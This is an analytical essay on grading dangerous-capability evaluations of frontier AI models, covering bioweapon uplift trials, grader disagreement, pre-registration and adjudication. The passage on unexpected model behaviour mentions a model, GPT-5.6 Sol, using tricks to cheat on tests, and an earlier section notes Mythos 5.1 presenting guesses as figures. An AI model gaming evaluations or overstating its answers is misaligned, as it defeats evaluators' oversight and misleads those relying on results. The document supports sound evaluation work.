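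These counts describe only the AI group. To measure how much the models helped or hindered people in choosing components, researchers would have to recode the internet group in the same way and compare the results. Neither team was deciding whether a model had reached a company's threshold, so only the interpretation of a study changed.

### Claude Opus 4 and the stronger safeguards

Anthropic had to make such a decision in May 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. A model reached the company's threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3.

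Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude Opus 4 or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with the safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic did not report how many graders there were or how closely they agreed.

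| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (± 13) | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (± 11) | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% (± 13) | 2.53 |

Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest ratio at which it considered the risk acceptable. It expected significant additional risk if the ratio was 5 or more, or if the difference in scores reached 80 percentage points. Opus 4's ratio was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It did rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4.

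Opus 4 was close enough to the threshold that small differences in grading could have changed the result. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. In a group of 8 to 10 people, a grader could have lowered the average that much by taking 20 to 25 points off a single plan. A stricter grader who took four points off every plan in all the groups would also have pushed Opus 4 just over the threshold.

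The rubric had changed since Anthropic's previous trial. Rescoring old plans with Deloitte's updated version gave an uplift of 1.53 times for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. This rescoring keeps the comparison between models fair, but a threshold of 2.8 may not mean the same under both versions, because a rubric that is harder on the control group raises the ratio.

A different aggregation rule would have changed the result much more. Opus 4 came close to the threshold on the average score, but every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. If one critical failure had been enough to fail a plan, every plan would have failed, and there would have been no uplift to measure.

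Anthropic had good reason to use the average when it was trying to rule out a danger, because a determined group with more than two days could correct some of its errors. The average is less suitable for showing that a model has the capability, because it includes credit for plans that would have failed.

Another test had less reliable grading but a wider margin. Outside experts graded answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, and a model had to beat human experts on at least 27 to reach the threshold. Opus 4 did so on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered the test to have "low scoring reliability due to human grading" but gave no figure for agreement between graders. Even so, the graders would have had to change ten verdicts in Opus 4's favor for it to reach the threshold.

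Anthropic based its safeguards decision on more than these two tests. Specialists from Deloitte who questioned Opus 4 over three days found substantially more risk in some parts of the process. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two automated virology tasks. Anthropic treated a score above 0.80 on these tasks as a sign of the capability and a score below 0.50 as ruling it out. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive made the final decision to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

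Anthropic applied the safeguards without finding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It described them as precautionary and provisional, and said that further testing might show that the model had crossed it. Regrading the plans to give a ratio of 2.9 would therefore have moved the score across the line without changing Opus 4's safeguards. A much lower ratio would have removed one reason for the safeguards, but the other test results would have remained. The trial does not show that changing any single code would have changed the decision.

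### Novel weapons and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has since divided its biological and chemical threshold in two. CB-1 covers models that can help people with basic technical training make existing kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers those that can help develop novel ones. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines a CB-2 model as one that can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Such a model would let a well-resourced team do work that otherwise requires one of a few world-leading specialists.

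Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, though it doesn't claim to have proved that they do. Small differences in the relevant scores therefore no longer affect the safeguards. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks. The first score is only 0.01 above the threshold, but Anthropic would have applied the same safeguards if it had been below.

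The same is true of a test in which models design DNA that might escape a supplier's safety screening. In 2025, success with one pathogen was enough to reach the threshold, provided the design evaded multiple screening methods. For Mythos 5.1, the lowest level of concern required success with all ten pathogens, and the model succeeded with one. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring can reject valid designs and pass some that would not work, and it intends to stop using the test.

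Disputes over grading now matter more for CB-2. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited set of partners in April 2026, went through two uplift trials that used written plans. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol. The protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6.

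Counting critical failures is a compromise between an average and a veto. A protocol with one critical failure is as unworkable as a protocol with six, but it probably needs less outside help to repair. The counts also seem to vary for reasons other than capability. Opus 4.6 is newer and generally stronger than Opus 4.5, yet its protocols averaged one more critical failure. Mythos Preview's protocols averaged 1.3 fewer than Opus 4.5's, a difference only slightly larger than that unexpected rise. Without knowing how many graders there were and how closely they agreed, it is hard to tell how much of either difference came from the models.

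In the second trial, participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario, and expert graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. A plan must meet both criteria to count, so a grader's doubt about either one is enough to rule it out. At least twelve experts also questioned the model directly and gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, another part of the summary, lists reasons that include the model's tendency to over-engineer and its difficulty telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.

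The CB-2 threshold has changed. According to *CB Threat Models*, the version for Mythos Preview concerned giving expert teams help with weapons whose potential harm exceeds that of historical events. Anthropic had revised the threshold by the time of its August Risk Report, and the wording for Mythos 5.1 is about substitution for experts. A negative finding in April and another in September therefore concern somewhat different questions.

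### Experts who rate their own sessions

The expert ratings for Claude Mythos 5.1 show how far graders can differ on CB-2. Specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated them from 0 to 4 for uplift and from 0 to 3 for feasibility. On the uplift scale, 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 means guidance comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's.

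Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and gave it a 3. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The median of these ratings is 3 ("comparable to a specialist") and the average is 2 ("saves an expert time"), so the description of the model depends on which one is reported. The median rating from the biology experts was 2.

Each expert rated the scenarios from their own sessions, so these scores do not measure inter-rater agreement. The third chemist may have applied a stricter standard, asked about a harder problem, or had less success getting help from the model. Anthropic could separate these explanations by having each expert rate the others' transcripts as well as their own.

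The disagreement had no obvious effect on the finding, because no expert has yet given any model a 4, the rating closest to the CB-2 definition. As with the staff survey, Anthropic does not say how many experts would have to give a 4 to change the finding, so it is unclear whether a single generous expert could change it.

Another exercise gave less support to a negative finding. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included a plant disease specialist. Independent experts graded all five plans and gave these two teams slightly higher marks, but could not reliably tell their plans from the others. The best team without a plant disease specialist scored higher than one of these two teams on every measure.

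Anthropic and the company that ran the exercise agreed that generalists could largely close the gap with the model's help, though specialists kept a modest advantage in spotting technical details. This comes close to substituting for scarce expertise, at least in a defensive task. There were only five plans, so a change in the marks for one could have altered the ranking. Showing how much of the specialists' advantage was real would have required more plans, or several independent sets of marks for these five.

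| Evaluation | Graders | Agreement | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, weapon plans | Deloitte, number not given | Not reported | 2.8 and 5 times the control score |
| Opus 4, knowledge questions | Outside experts, number not given | Anthropic called reliability low but gave no figure | Better than experts on 27 of 33 |
| Mythos 5.1, scenario ratings | Panel of specialists, each rating their own scenarios | Individual ratings in a chart | No rule stated, though 4 means a world-leading expert |
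| Mythos 5.1, crop defence | Independent experts, number not given | Not reported | None stated |

The STREAM reporting standard would require more detail about these graders.

### Disqualifying weaknesses in Claude Opus 5.5

On September 22, 2026, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biological and chemical evaluations. It had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had "considered disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1.

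Anthropic listed four main weaknesses in Mythos 5.1: few novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and a tendency to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Experts also reported that the model gave figures that proved to be guesses, and defended plans until someone challenged it.

A disqualifying weakness works like a critical failure, except that it rules out the finding that a model has the capability, not just one plan. The reasoning is sound, though limited, because a team can't replace a specialist with a model if it needs a specialist to catch the model's mistakes. In the Active Site trial, too, many novices acted on choices that someone with more training might have questioned.

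It is hard to decide when a weakness is bad enough to be disqualifying. Human specialists also make mistakes and overstate what their designs can do, and a well-resourced team may include people able to check some of the work. When Anthropic summarised its finding on Opus 5.5, it did not give a score at which a weakness becomes disqualifying, or say how many people made that judgement or how closely they agreed. Recoding one weakness as tolerable would not change the finding if each weakness is enough to support it alone, but could if only the combination is enough. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release, but Anthropic made the threshold finding itself.

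OpenAI also gave no rule for combining its evidence when it found in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. But OpenAI's experts could check an attack by running it, whereas Anthropic has to rely on experts' opinions of what a plan for a novel weapon would achieve, and on its own staff's judgement of which weaknesses are decisive.

Anthropic has limited what depends on that judgement. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It had already restricted Mythos 5.1's help with sensitive biological research, even though it found that the model was below CB-2.

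## Fixing the rules in advance and settling disputes

When Anthropic summarised its finding on Claude Opus 5.5, it did not say how severe a weakness must be to rule out a dangerous capability. Evaluators can narrow this kind of discretion through pre-registration, which means recording the grading and decision rules, with a date, before seeing any results. They can also use adjudication, a set procedure for items on which graders disagree. Together these make it harder to choose a grade for its effect on the result and leave a record of which grades were in doubt, though neither guarantees that the grades are correct.

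### A protocol for judged items

The first six steps come before anyone sees a result.

1. Define each item, including what the model may use, how software reads its answers, and who the graders should imagine following a plan.
2. Write example codings, mostly of borderline cases, and give the reason for each.
3. List the grounds for excluding a run, and have someone other than the graders apply them without knowing whether the run would pass.
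4. State the aggregation rule and the line.
5. Decide how to treat ambiguous answers, missing answers and results close to the line.
6. Date the plan and give a copy to someone outside the company.
7. Have two graders code every item independently, without knowing which model produced it or how many items the model has passed so far.
8. Send each disagreement to a third grader, who does not see the first two codes. The majority decides, unless the third grader declares the item unresolved. Keep all the original codes.
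9. If one respondent needs a follow-up question, put the same question to all of them.
10. Log every departure from the plan, and report the result with and without it.

Technical details in the first step that seem minor can change the results. The blog post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a joint exercise from late 2024 in which government-backed testing bodies from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model. They used the same style of prompt but got different results, because their software read the answers differently and set different limits on how much text the model could write.

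Blinding is difficult because graders may recognise a model by its style. Evaluators can mix the model's answers with those of older models and of people, in random order, which also makes it hard for a grader to keep track of the model's score. Even imperfect blinding helps, because a grader who suspects which model wrote an answer still doesn't know whether that answer will decide the result.

The ninth step would have prevented the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6. The same problem arises when evaluators recheck only some of the grades. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, worked out what happens when a second assessor reviews only the cases in which the first one found an event, such as a heart attack. An event then counts only if both assessors see it. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the two assessors' chances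 of recording an event that did not happen, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their chances of missing one that did, and their mistakes are independent, the combined rates are

φ = φ₁φ₂ and θ = θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₁θ₂.

If all four rates are 10%, false events fall to 1% but missed events rise to 19%. In a capability evaluation, this corresponds to rechecking only the passes, which makes a dangerous model look safer. Rechecking only the fails misses 1% of real successes and credits 19% of real failures. This inflates the score, but it is the better choice for a cautious company that can't check everything. Kahan and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the first assessor sends on every case except those that are definitely not events.

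### Ten tasks worked through

Suppose a model has to explain why ten harmless laboratory experiments failed and write a corrected plan for each. Under rules dated before the first run, a plan passes if a trained technician who followed it would get the experiment to work. The threshold is six passes. If the test software crashes, the evaluators run the task again. If an item remains unresolved, they calculate the result once with it as a pass and once with it as a fail. If a different grade on one disputed item would change the result, the company takes precautions and an outside reviewer examines the disputed items.

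The software crashes during task 4, and a colleague who sees only the server logs orders a rerun. The graders then code the answers.

| Tasks | First grader | Second grader | Third grader | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Pass | Pass | Not needed | Pass |
| 5 to 7 | Fail | Fail | Not needed | Fail |
| 8 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 9 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 10 | Pass | Fail | Unresolved | Unresolved |
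| Total passes | 6 | 5 | | 5 or 6 |

The first grader's codings alone would have placed the model at the threshold, and the second grader's just below it. The plan for task 10 leaves out a step that some technicians would add without being told, and none of the example codings covers this. Because task 10 decides the result, the company sends the three disputed answers to the reviewer, mixed with a few undisputed ones.

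A team without these rules could have put the model below the threshold in several defensible ways. It could have relied on the second grader, who may have been more experienced. It could have dropped task 10 as ambiguous, leaving 5 passes out of 9, or 56%, which is below the 60% threshold. Or it could have asked the first grader to reconsider only task 10. Even an honest team could have done any of these if it knew the total while it was deciding.

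### Existing practice

In 2024 METR published an example protocol, with rules fixed in advance, for testing whether a model could cause serious harm by acting autonomously. METR wanted a procedure that companies could specify ahead of time and outsiders could check, and that relied as little as possible on "subjective judgment calls by a small group of people". Evaluators would average the scores from each task's runs, combine the averages into an overall score measured in hours of human work, and compare it with thresholds agreed beforehand. Someone would also read the transcript of every run without full marks to see whether a fault in the test was the cause.

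METR did not think it could defend a full set of thresholds. It offered only one very conservative threshold, judging that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk. Frontier models now score far above that, so the protocol is interesting mainly for its method.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers several steps of the ten-step protocol. For full credit, a report must state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before running the test. If people graded the answers, the report must also state whether they were blinded, how many graded each item, how the evaluators settled disagreements, and how closely the graders agreed. Another criterion covers what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a company could fully meet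 the standard while describing a poor evaluation.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria were not even partly met by any of the three reports. The missing information included example questions and what evidence would have changed each company's conclusion.

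| Report | Criteria met at least in part, on its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

For pivotal items, the most relevant omission is what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine the results into a higher or lower finding. Without that, a reader may be able to tell that one item would have moved a test score across its threshold, but not whether this would have changed the overall finding. Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, all now old, and had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

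They also give an example of how much the definition of an item can matter. On a virology test in which models pick one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio, which designed the test, later required models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder format only after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But if OpenAI had committed to the easier format in advance, following that plan faithfully would have hidden a real gain.

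Pre-registration is most useful when results disappoint the researcher. In a study of scaffolding, Gringras reported that three of five directional predictions had failed. Readers would not have known what those predictions were without a dated record.

### When a model does something unexpected

No plan can list everything a model might do, and few evaluators would have written a rule in advance for each of the tricks GPT-5.6 Sol used to cheat. In the ten-task example, suppose the model had copied its answer to task 7 from a file that the evaluators left behind by mistake. If the rules don't mention this, someone has to decide afterwards whether the run is a fail. Counting it as a pass would raise the total to 6 or 7, depending on task 10, and the model would reach the threshold either way.

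A default rule can cover such cases even if nobody predicted them. For example, the plan could say that evaluators will report the result under both codes, close the loophole and run the task again. It could also name the person who decides cases the rules don't cover. Someone still has to use judgement, but everyone can see that they did so after the results were in.

Changing a rule midway is more tempting when the old one looks wrong. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a test item that gives a model two conflicting instructions, each naming a colour, and then tells it to follow "the previous instruction". The expected response was to point out the ambiguity. All three models in a pilot chose a colour instead, though not the same one, and Reynolds came to suspect that the expected response was wrong. He left it unchanged and planned to have reviewers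 reconsider it without seeing the models' answers. This is slower than correcting the item immediately, but it prevents the models' behaviour from determining the standard they have to meet.

The danger is greater when a whole evaluation needs replacing. METR's protocol recommended that a company whose model crossed a cautious early threshold should often pause and build a better test before taking expensive precautions. But it warned that the company would then face intense pressure to build a test that produced the result it wanted, and called for independent experts to scrutinise the new test.

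Some evaluators object to any binding rules, because an unexpected result may show that the original test measured the wrong thing. Reed and colleagues accept this objection. They ask companies to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantial increase in risk, but allow them to depart from it as they learn more. This seems about right for a company's overall determination, but it is too loose for coding individual items, where the rules can be much more specific and outsiders would find it harder to detect someone bending them.

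### Settling disagreements without hiding them

The most common way to settle a disagreement is to discuss it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used discussion to check scales that describe how much a test question demands of different abilities. Three people independently rated each of 900 questions from 0 to 5. If the highest and lowest ratings differed by two points or more, the raters discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise the majority rating stood. There was always a majority, because at least two of three ratings within a point of each other must match.

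Agreement before the meetings was already good, averaging 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is conventionally acceptable. When raters discussed their differences, it emerged that some had misread a term, some lacked the knowledge to judge a hard question, and some could not explain their own rating, perhaps because they had been tired. In such cases, a meeting serves its purpose by correcting mistakes.

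Discussing items until graders agree does harm when they hold different standards, because a final code of "fail" looks the same whether all the graders saw a fatal flaw or one of them gave in after an hour. Excluding the items that stay in dispute is no better. An example answer in STREAM, written to show good reporting, describes graders who discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes and drop the question if they can't agree, which happens with 7% of responses. This procedure is transparent, but the dropped responses are the ones most likely to be pivotal. In a test of 100 items with a margin of four, the seven excluded items could reverse the result.

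Reynolds proposes a way to adjudicate graders' disagreements without forcing them to agree. Graders first record their codes separately. An adjudicator then assigns each disagreement to one of four causes before deciding whether the item should receive a final code. The table applies the scheme to invented cases from capability evaluations.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | A grader read the wrong row of the rubric | Correct the code |
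| Missing or different information | Only one grader saw the log of the run | Give both the log and have them code again |
| Defective item | The task can be read in two ways | Rewrite the task, and report the current result under both readings |
| Conflicting criteria | One grader has a novice in mind, the other a technician | Ask whoever owns the threshold to choose, and keep both codes until then |

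Items that no one can settle stay in the dataset, marked as ambiguous. Sometimes it is better to give an item two codes. In Reynolds's pilot, a model refused to reveal a secret word but repeated the word while explaining its refusal. A single pass or fail would hide either the refusal or the leak.

The scheme is promising but barely tested. Reynolds wrote the 18 test items and graded all 54 answers alone, so there is no evidence yet that two adjudicators would assign the same disagreement to the same cause. This matters because an adjudicator who dislikes a result could call a conflict of standards a coding error and "correct" it. The main protection is to keep the original codes, so that anyone can recompute the result without the adjudicator's changes.

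This answers the worry about forced consensus fairly well. It is a good reason not to require agreement or discard the first codes, but the worry isn't an argument against having a third person review the disputed items.

### Does adjudication change conclusions?

Medicine has by far the most evidence on this question. In many trials, the doctors treating the patients first report whether an event such as a stroke has occurred, and a central committee that does not know who received which treatment then reviews their reports. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, an analysis of a stroke trial, cites a 2016 Cochrane review that compared the two sets of judgements across 47 trials. On average, both led to the same estimated treatment effect, with a ratio of 1.00 between the estimates (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

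*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in seven large trials sponsored by the drug company Novartis. As in the protocol above, two experts first reviewed each case independently. If they disagreed, the full committee discussed the case, instead of a third expert reviewing it alone, and the chair broke ties. The adjudicators confirmed between 88% and 99% of the reported cardiovascular deaths, depending on the trial, but only 62% to 88% of the reported hospitalisations for heart failure. Even so, the estimated treatment effects were mostly similar whether calculated from reported or confirmed events.

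The exception was PARAGON-HF, a trial with a borderline result. With the committee's codes, the drug narrowly missed a significant benefit. With the treating doctors' codes, the result was nominally positive, as it was when experts recoded the cases under less strict criteria. The trial's official finding, that the drug was not superior, did not change. But two defensible sets of codes led to opposite statistical results, and this happened close to the significance threshold, where we would expect it from the mathematics of pivotal items.

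It is not obvious which set was right. About 92% of the committee's rejections in PARAGON-HF were due to inadequate paperwork rather than evidence that the doctor was wrong. Patients with rejected hospitalisations went on to die at nearly the same rate as those with confirmed ones (26% and 28%), so many of the rejected events may have been real. Several of the analysts work for Novartis, which sponsored the trial and would have benefited from the looser coding, but the mortality figures don't depend on anyone's opinion of the paperwork. The plan for a capability evaluation must therefore specify how to score missing evidence. If an incomplete transcript automatically counts as the model failing the task, a strict adjudicator will make models look safer than they are.

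Adjudication seems to matter more when the first assessors know who received the treatment. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* notes that such assessors often exaggerate effects, although central review made no difference to the safety findings in the stroke trial it examines. In unblinded cancer trials, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local and central estimates of the treatment effect differed slightly for time until the disease progressed, but found no evidence of a difference for tumour response. Only about half of the reports that claimed to have both assessments published both results.

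The medical averages do not show that capability evaluations can do without adjudication. A clinical trial compares two groups, and a blinded assessor's mistakes affect both. If the assessor wrongly records 5% of non-events as events and misses 5% of events, a true difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to 18, but the mistakes do not create a difference between groups that are the same. Most capability evaluations compare one model with a fixed threshold, so there is no second group to offset a lenient grader's errors. Company graders also often know which model they are grading, which makes their evaluations more like unblinded trials, where adjudication helps.

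### Shared bias and scarce experts

A third grader helps only if the three make different mistakes. If each has a 10% chance of miscoding an item and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one grader.

Kahan and colleagues simulated trials that would detect a real effect 80% of the time if every assessment were correct. With a single assessor who was wrong in 20% of cases, the detection rate fell to about 40%. Three assessors whose judgements were only weakly correlated raised it to 56%, but three who nearly always agreed left it at 40%. Going from five assessors to seven added less than four percentage points, even when the correlation was weak.

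Biosecurity is a small field, and three specialists who trained in the same laboratories may underestimate a novice in the same way. Discussion can make this worse, because a group may follow its most confident member. Choosing a third grader from another institution or discipline should help, as should having graders commit to a code before they talk. But the only direct check is to include answers whose correct grade is already known. The objection therefore holds against adjudication on its own, and a company that reports "three experts agreed" without such a check has not ruled out a shared error.

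Expert time is a more practical obstacle. Wandel and colleagues cite an estimate that central adjudication costs more than £2,000 for each event it corrects. Zhou and colleagues report that rating 50 questions on one scale took 30 to 60 minutes, so their 2,700 ratings would have taken roughly 27 to 54 hours, not counting meetings. Long laboratory plans take much longer to grade. Reed and colleagues normally had two analysts assess each evaluation independently, but they had time for only one initial assessment of the Gemini report.

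The two-plus-one design produces the same majority codes as three full gradings, with less work. If two independent graders each have a 10% error rate, they disagree on 18% of items, so a test of 100 items needs about 218 gradings instead of 300. If that is still too many, evaluators can have a second expert grade a random sample, and extend the double grading to the whole test only if the score is near the threshold or the sample shows poor agreement. Someone who is not grading should make that decision. The extra work would then fall mainly on evaluations where one code might matter. The cost of a few more days of expert time is a weak reason to skip it when developing a frontier model or delaying its release costs so much more.

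### Three rules for results near the line

Even after good adjudication, some results are so close to the threshold that changing the grade on one item would change the decision. A company can handle these results in one of three ways. It can use a single threshold and treat the model as above or below it, however small the margin. It can add a safety margin by acting at a lower score, such as five passes instead of six. Or it can set a middle zone, where these results lead to precautions or outside review before anyone makes a final decision.

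A simple example shows the trade-off. Suppose a model is scored out of ten, the threshold is six, and the correct score is the one perfect grading would give. The evaluators' total is correct 60% of the time, one point too high 20% of the time and one point too low 20% of the time. Under the middle-zone rule, totals of five and six go to outside reviewers, who reach the right answer 90% of the time. The table shows how often each rule leads to the wrong decision.

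| Score under perfect grading | Type of mistake | Single line | Safety margin of one | Middle zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | False alarm | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | False alarm | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| 6 | Missed danger | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| 7 | Missed danger | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The single line is the worst rule near the threshold if missed dangers are the main concern. The safety margin eliminates missed dangers but causes many false alarms. The middle zone reduces both kinds of mistake for models next to the line, but it requires reviewing half of the models in the table if the four scores are equally common.

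The choice between the margin and the middle zone depends on how much more harmful a missed danger is than a false alarm. If the four scores are equally common and reviews cost nothing, the middle zone is better until a missed danger is nine times as harmful, and the margin is better beyond that. If the reviewers are right 95% of the time, the break-even ratio rises to 19. A company can also tell its reviewers to treat remaining doubt as a reason for safeguards, which makes the middle zone work more like the margin.

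These figures cover only final decisions. If precautions apply during the review, a dangerous model in the middle zone is not released without safeguards during that time. The middle zone is therefore the best default for most thresholds, provided that the review is quick and the precautions are tolerable. A safety margin is easier to justify for the most catastrophic harms, where a missed danger could be hundreds of times worse than a delay.

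Recoding one item can also move a result into or out of the zone, but that only changes whether someone takes a second look, which matters much less than whether the safeguards apply at all. Because one ruling can change several disputed items at once, the zone should include any result that a single ruling could reverse, even if no single item could.

METR's 2024 protocol had a rule of this kind for sampling noise. If a company needed to be 95% confident that a model was below a threshold, and the 95% confidence interval included the threshold, it had to run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. It could repeat the runs until the interval fell below the threshold, with a statistical correction because each repetition is another chance of a lucky result. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, but it does not cover disputed codes.

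### What companies and outside auditors have to do

Companies have already acted as though they had a middle zone. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them, and OpenAI tightened its security around Astra before finding that the model had reached the Critical level. In both cases the company itself decided that the evidence was close enough to the threshold.

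The frameworks make some of this routine through Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the external reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but a disagreement between graders triggers neither.

Outside audits may become more common. The White House said on December 3, 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A duty to hire an auditor does not by itself give the auditor access to graded answers. An audit could also confirm that a company followed its procedures without testing whether another grader would reach the same result.

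To test that, an auditor would need the dated plan, the original codes, the reasons for exclusions and the log of departures. The auditor could then regrade a random sample and every disputed item, and recompute the result. Freedom to publish also matters, because a company is unlikely to volunteer that its finding depended on one code. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, follows principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It has published reports independently of the developers, including one on GPT-5.5.
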